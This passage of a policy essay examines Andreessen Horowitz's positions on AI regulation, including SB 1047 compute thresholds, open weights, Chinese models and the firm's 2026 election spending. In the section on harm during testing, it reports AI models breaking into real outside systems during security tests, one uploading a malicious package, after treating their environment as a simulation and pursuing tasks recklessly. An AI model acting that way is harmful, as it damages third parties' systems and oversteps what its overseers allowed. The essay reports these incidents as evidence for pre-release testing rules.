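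Andreessen has told a related story, in which a senior official said the government would confine AI to two or three big companies. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, gave no direct yes or no when an interviewer asked him about this. The evidence is therefore the recollection of two partners in the same firm, which nobody has clearly confirmed or denied. An official may well have said something like this, since the United States did classify much of its nuclear research. But the administration never classified AI research in this way, and its published advice on open models leaned against restricting them.

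"AI is math" is a weak argument. Missile guidance is also math, and governments control its export. Biden's order and SB 1047 attached duties to enormous computations, and neither would have stopped anyone from publishing an equation. Horowitz makes a stronger point when he says that the Soviet Union got the bomb despite the secrecy. He also wonders whether classification held back physics, but admits he doesn't know what the government classified.

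### Harm before anyone uses the model

Regulating use rather than development is right for most harms. Someone who commits fraud with an AI tool has committed fraud, and a company whose hiring software discriminates has broken civil rights law. Regulating models by the amount of computation used to train them would not help the victims in either case.

SB 1047 was about much larger harms. a16z responded that federal law already makes it a crime to create bioweapons or launch large cyberattacks. But the bioweapons statute that Ramaswamy cited in the letter forbids developing or even possessing such a weapon, not just using it, because legislators didn't want to wait for an epidemic before prosecuting. Existing law therefore already applies before use when the harm is large enough.

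Open weights make waiting riskier. The owner of a closed model can cut off a criminal's account or fix a flaw for every user at once. With an open model, anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The firm accepts this and signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose signatories acknowledge that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

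Ramaswamy and Perault conclude that the developers of open models should not be liable for what others do with them. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, who compared tracing a model's outputs to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. This is a good argument against a duty to monitor, which an open developer could never fulfil, but also for testing the model before release, since testing it afterwards would be too late.

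In 2026, AI models caused harm during testing, before any customer was involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal their actions. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

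The firm could reply that running a test is itself a use, and that a company whose model breaks into someone's network should answer for it under existing law. But the main American computer-crime statute punishes people who intentionally access a system without permission, and nobody at Anthropic meant to break into anything. A victim could sue for negligence, but the court would then examine how carefully the company had contained and tested its model, which is part of development. One of a16z's complaints about SB 1047 was that it applied to developers even if they never sold their model, but after these incidents that looks like a strength of the bill.

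### What a compute threshold measures

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

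6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, extra duties for "systemic risk" | 10^25 | Above |
| SB 1047, fine-tuning a model already covered | 3 × 10^25 | Does not apply |
| Biden's 2023 order; SB 1047, training a new model | 10^26 | Below |

a16z was wrong about the model in the middle row, Meta's Llama. The firm warned Wiener that at least three existing models, including Llama, already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25. But that threshold was for fine-tuning (training an existing model further), and it counted only the compute used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. Meta trained Llama from scratch, so the threshold that applied was 10^26, and Llama was well below it. To reach the fine-tuning threshold, a startup would have needed about four-fifths of the compute Meta used to train Llama.

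The firm was right that fixed thresholds become outdated quickly. It cited an estimate that the training compute of AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a successor to Llama would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months. But the $100 million condition would have exempted many cheaper models. The firm called this condition largely meaningless because several of its startups had raised well over $100 million, but the condition applied to the cost of training one model, not the total a company had raised.

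Compute is also a poor measure of danger, as Horowitz's side maintains. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total and below even the EU's threshold. Yet it matched or beat Llama on many tests. Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on a stronger one's outputs to give it some of the same abilities with little compute. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

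A developer knows how much compute a model will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide which models to test, but it doesn't show which of them are safe.

### The 500-mile-an-hour car

Horowitz also objects to regulating harms that people have only imagined. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a July 2024 podcast episode, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) compared the two candidates' technology policies. In a passage Masnick quotes, Horowitz likened the White House's approach to outlawing cars when they first came out because someone might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and can't be controlled. He said AI was already tutoring children, and officials would take this away for fear of a machine nobody had come close to building. He would wait to regulate until something happened that needed it.

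Neither the order nor SB 1047 would have outlawed anything like a tutoring program. Carmakers must certify that a car meets federal safety standards before selling it in the United States, so cars are an example of regulating a product before anyone uses it.

The history of car regulation gives Horowitz more support. Congress passed the main car safety law in 1966, more than half a century after Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and by then engineers knew which features killed people. Rules written in 1908 would probably have been bad. But cars crash one at a time, so a country can learn from each crash and still have time to act. The argument for acting earlier on AI is that the first serious accident might be very large, or might involve model weights that nobody can recall. People still disagree about how likely that is, and the comparison with cars doesn't help settle it.

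In July 2024, Horowitz could fairly say that the feared events hadn't happened. Two years later, models from three companies had broken into other people's systems without being asked. Those were actual events, so by his own standard they are a reason to consider rules on how companies test and contain their models.

In the same passage, he also mocked officials who believed that only a few companies would be able to field large models, saying they had apparently never heard of distillation. DeepSeek's success a few months later suggests that he understood the market better than they did.

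### Who has to comply

Research on Europe's privacy law gives good support in principle to the claim that rules on developers burden startups most. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that some startups have no lawyer on staff. Legislators have since adopted the simple solution of exempting startups.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers of the most advanced models with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full safety framework.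 Smaller developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents.

Neither law's main duties apply to a startup with ten employees, but they do apply to OpenAI, which a16z partly owns. The revenue threshold has its own weakness, because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a very capable model without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which a16z helped fund in 2024, announced at its founding that it would release no product before building superintelligence.

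For open developers, the details of a law can matter more than its thresholds. Ramaswamy and Perault note that a law requiring developers to revoke a licence is in effect a ban, because nobody can revoke an open-source licence. They also object that early drafts of RAISE covered any model "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, although the developer of a freely downloadable model can't know where people run it. These are real problems, but legislators can fix them. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes recent debates in California in which open-source developers explained such mismatches to lawmakers and won changes that kept the bills' safety goals.

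### Chinese models and cheap attacks

The firm's remaining argument is that restricting American AI helps China, and it now applies this mostly to open models. In October 2025 Anjney Midha, then a partner at a16z, called open-source AI China's game, though he expected Western companies to recover (Nolan, 2025, *Open-source AI is ‘China’s game right now’*). Ramaswamy and Perault write that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, so it describes OpenRouter's customers better than AI users in general.

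Horowitz worries about values as well as market share. According to the firm's summary of an April 2026 episode, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Chinese models are running inside every major American company, and their weights will shape how devices answer questions about Tiananmen Square. "Every" is surely an exaggeration, but American companies do depend on these models. The Republican chairs of two House committees reached a similar view in November 2026, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, another company a16z has backed. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended keeping them out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models.

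It is much less clear that American regulation caused this. Ramaswamy and Perault think that talk of bans probably discouraged open releases. But no ban passed, and a company that sells access to its model has an obvious commercial reason to keep the weights private. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public, yet its developers lead in open models. Those rules, however, apply to public services and largely exempt research, which is close to the distinction Horowitz wants between regulating use and regulating development.

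Open models also help criminals. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

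The firm had already answered this kind of worry in July. In the open letter, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' so they can find and fix weaknesses first. Two days later, another podcast episode, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), covered why Horowitz considers open models critical for security and competition. The argument is reasonable for a bank with a large security team, but less comforting for a small hospital that takes months to install an update, because a free model doesn't come with staff to run it.

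Still, a general American restriction on open models would do little to stop the attacks that the British agency described. The attackers could download Chinese models, and some were already getting around the controls on closed ones. American startups would lose access to domestic open models and become more dependent on Chinese ones. On the evidence available in November 2026, Horowitz is right to oppose such a restriction.

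This reasoning applies only to models about as capable as those already available for download. A developer who releases the weights of a much stronger model permanently gives attackers something they couldn't get before. Few developers could release such a model, and nearly all of them have the resources to test it for a few weeks first. The firm's roadmap includes federal tests for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't propose requiring developers to pass them before releasing a model.

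## Backing politicians on one issue, and what came of it

In December 2023, Horowitz announced in "Politics and the Future" that a16z would enter politics for the first time. He called its partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" and said all the money they gave would go toward supporting candidates who wanted an optimistic future built on technology or opposing those who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

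In the 2024 agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz narrowed the issue on which they judged politicians from technology to startups. They promised to support politicians who support Little Tech, oppose those who oppose it, and work in good faith with those who are sympathetic but have concerns. They said a politician's party and views on other issues would make no difference.

### Why a small industry might care about one thing

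Suppose a senator is deciding how to vote on a cryptocurrency bill. Most voters in the state mildly prefer strict rules, but hardly any would switch candidates over the issue. A committee will spend $10 million for or against the senator depending on this one vote. By siding with the committee, the senator gains $10 million of advertising and loses almost no votes. The committee has more influence if it is willing to back either party, because a donor who always supports Republicans has nothing to offer a Democrat and can't credibly threaten a Republican.

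In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, Karpf (2023), who later attacked the Little Tech agenda, called the 2023 announcement the most common kind of corporate behaviour, in which a large company gives money to candidates who help its investments. He thought legislators were looking harder at the firm's companies because they had been paying attention. One of his examples was Axie Infinity, a crypto-based online game that he described as a colossal Ponzi scheme.

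Karpf is right that the motive is ordinary, but the open threat is less common, since most companies give modest sums to incumbents and seldom campaign to remove a legislator. He also wondered whether the two men only wanted attention, but the amount they went on to spend showed that they wanted more than that.

### A candidate who is half right

The rule is hard to apply when each candidate supports only part of the agenda. Andreessen and Horowitz want light rules on AI and more skilled immigration. One candidate might want to repeal every AI rule and halve the number of visas for engineers, while the opponent wants the reverse. Ignoring "other issues" doesn't help, because both of these are Little Tech issues, and Andreessen and Horowitz never explain how to weigh them. An AI company with an all-American staff and one whose founders are on student visas could reasonably back different candidates.

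The firm could treat both candidates as in-between cases and back neither. But the agenda runs from housing to nuclear power, and most politicians disagree with some part of it, so nearly all of them would count as in-between.

Donald Trump was a candidate of roughly this kind in 2024. In 2020, as president, he suspended new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. In June 2024 he said on a podcast hosted by technology investors that foreign graduates of American colleges should automatically get permanent residence.

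### Trump, Harris and crypto

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump the following month. Horowitz said, "For little tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice" (Chapman and Allison, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*). By then the firm had given $44 million to Fairshake, a super PAC that backs or opposes candidates based on their position on crypto. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

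In *Ben Horowitz Is Boring*, Oppenheimer writes that the endorsement surprised people partly because Horowitz had donated only to Democrats for decades. Oppenheimer gives three reasons for the change: President Biden's regulators had sued several crypto companies, his administration was more cautious about AI than the two men liked, and it wanted to tax unrealised gains. Oppenheimer suspects that their feelings were also hurt, because they complained on their podcast that Biden wouldn't meet them.

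Trump's platform specifically pledged to repeal Biden's AI order, and they had discussed it with him over a three-hour dinner at his golf club. Masnick quotes Horowitz recalling with approval that Trump told them "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", meaning against China.

In October 2024 Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would make a "significant donation" to groups supporting Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. Axios published the letter in *Scoop* (2024). Bloomberg, which had also seen the letter, confirmed the plan in *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024). Horowitz explained that Harris had been a friend for more than ten years. He wrote that the firm would keep its position because she had not yet stated a technology policy.

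That technically follows the rule, which covers the firm but not his private gifts. But his planned gifts to Trump's side were also private, and he had justified the endorsement by what Trump would do for startups. A politician would conclude that friendship with Horowitz can also bring in money, which weakens the threat a single-issue donor relies on.

The strategy worked best for crypto. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, puts the industry's 2024 election spending at $130 million. One of its targets, Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, lost his seat, and Fairshake took credit. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, with votes from 18 Senate Democrats. A donor that works with both parties would hope for that kind of bipartisan support,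 but it isn't known how many of the 18 were influenced by Brown's defeat.

### Two networks of AI money

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, applied the same model to AI. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It began with around $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Federal filings show that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The network spends through one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

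Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has the same two-party structure. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money doesn't go to elections. Many totals for "AI money" combine the two sides. For example, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's camps together.

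The table shows the two networks separately in eight races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). It leaves out safe seats and most of the primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
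| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
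| Colorado 8th district | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Bores is a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and his defeat in June was Leading the Future's clearest success. It is unclear whether its money caused the defeat, because Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress without gaining an ally. The $8.1 million it spent may still have been worthwhile as a warning to other legislators.

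In South Carolina, the money itself seems to have become an issue. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. (Sataua's higher figure for the race includes a committee that promotes data centres.) A single-issue donor has the most influence when voters have no opinion on the issue, but in 2026 a great many voters had opinions about AI. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

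The networks had apparently noticed this and mostly stayed out of contested general-election races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to those races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

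The November defeats are weak evidence of the spending's effect, though. *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* (Gil, 2026) reported that Democrats took both the House and the Senate. All three Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in these races lost and its one Democrat won, a pattern that a national swing could have produced even if the network had spent nothing.

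### How to count a win

The most quoted result is White's early count of twelve competitive races, in which the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine. This count is little evidence of how Leading the Future did. Most of the money on the losing side was spent by the crypto industry in a single race in Ohio, where it put $64 million into keeping Brown from returning to the Senate and he won anyway. Several of the other losses were for Public First or a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future. Based on White's and Sataua's lists together, South Carolina is the only one of the nine losses that involved Leading the Future, though White lists North Carolina separately as a mixed result.

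Fairshake's own account is much more favourable. Its spokesman told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) split the races by how close they were expected to be. By her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

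A political committee can get a high win rate for little money. By White's count before the election, crypto committees spent about $150,000 in each of 26 seats. That total of $3.9 million was about 2% of their spending, but it covered roughly a quarter of the seats they entered. The spending may still buy goodwill that could be useful when a bill comes up, but it is not evidence that the money changed who won.

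Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But it has little to boast about either, since the candidate it backed most heavily was Bores.

### What Trump's government did

Elections are only a means to the firm's ends, and the administration it helped to elect has now had almost two years to act.

| Demand | Main actions up to December 2026 |
|---|---|
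| Light rules on AI | Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day and published a plan in July 2025 that encouraged open models. In June 2026 his Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models. |
| One national AI rulebook | Trump signed an order in December 2025 pressing states to drop their own rules. California and New York have kept theirs. |
| An end to the campaign against crypto | The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its case against the crypto exchange Coinbase in February 2025. Trump signed the stablecoin law that July. |
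| More skilled immigration | Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas in September 2025. |
| Easier nuclear power | Trump ordered the nuclear regulator in May 2025 to decide on new reactors within 18 months. |

Crypto did best of the issues on the agenda, and it is also where the firm most obviously has its own money at stake. On their podcast, the founders called a16z the largest crypto investor in the world, and the firm was an early backer of Coinbase. Nuclear power got much of what was on the agenda, at least formally.

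The national AI rules that the firm began supporting after 2024 have stalled because a president can't override state laws by executive order. Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

The visa fee is the opposite of what the agenda called for. Like the cost of complying with the GDPR, it is a fixed cost that burdens small companies most. Trump turned out to support only part of the agenda, and the single-issue rule offers no way to judge whether startups benefited overall.

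### The June 2026 controls

The biggest surprise was in AI policy. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the administration's approach amounts to licensing in practice, although its executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

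Biden's order had imposed reporting duties but took no model off the market. Horowitz cares most about whether the government should control AI models or only their use. He opposed Biden and endorsed Trump, but Trump went further than Biden in controlling the models themselves.

At the end of June, Masnick argued on the technology site Techdirt that the founders wanted access and power, and that their complaint had never been about policy. He has good evidence from the podcast, where they said they had asked at least half a dozen times to meet Gary Gensler, who then ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and never got a meeting. They also talked warmly about getting to know Trump's family.

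But by their own account they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, which is far more access than most companies get, and they still objected to his policies. They also had plenty of access under Trump, who appointed Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z until shortly before, as a senior adviser on AI, but that didn't prevent the controls. The events of June 2026 show that their forecast about AI was wrong, but that is poor evidence of what they believed two years earlier.

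Horowitz could fairly say that Trump kept his specific promise to repeal Biden's order, and that two of the three reasons for the endorsement, crypto and the tax on unrealised gains, have held up well. He has less excuse for being surprised about the third, AI. He had heard Trump say over dinner that AI is "very scary" and that America must beat China to it, and both beliefs give a president reason to control who gets the strongest models.
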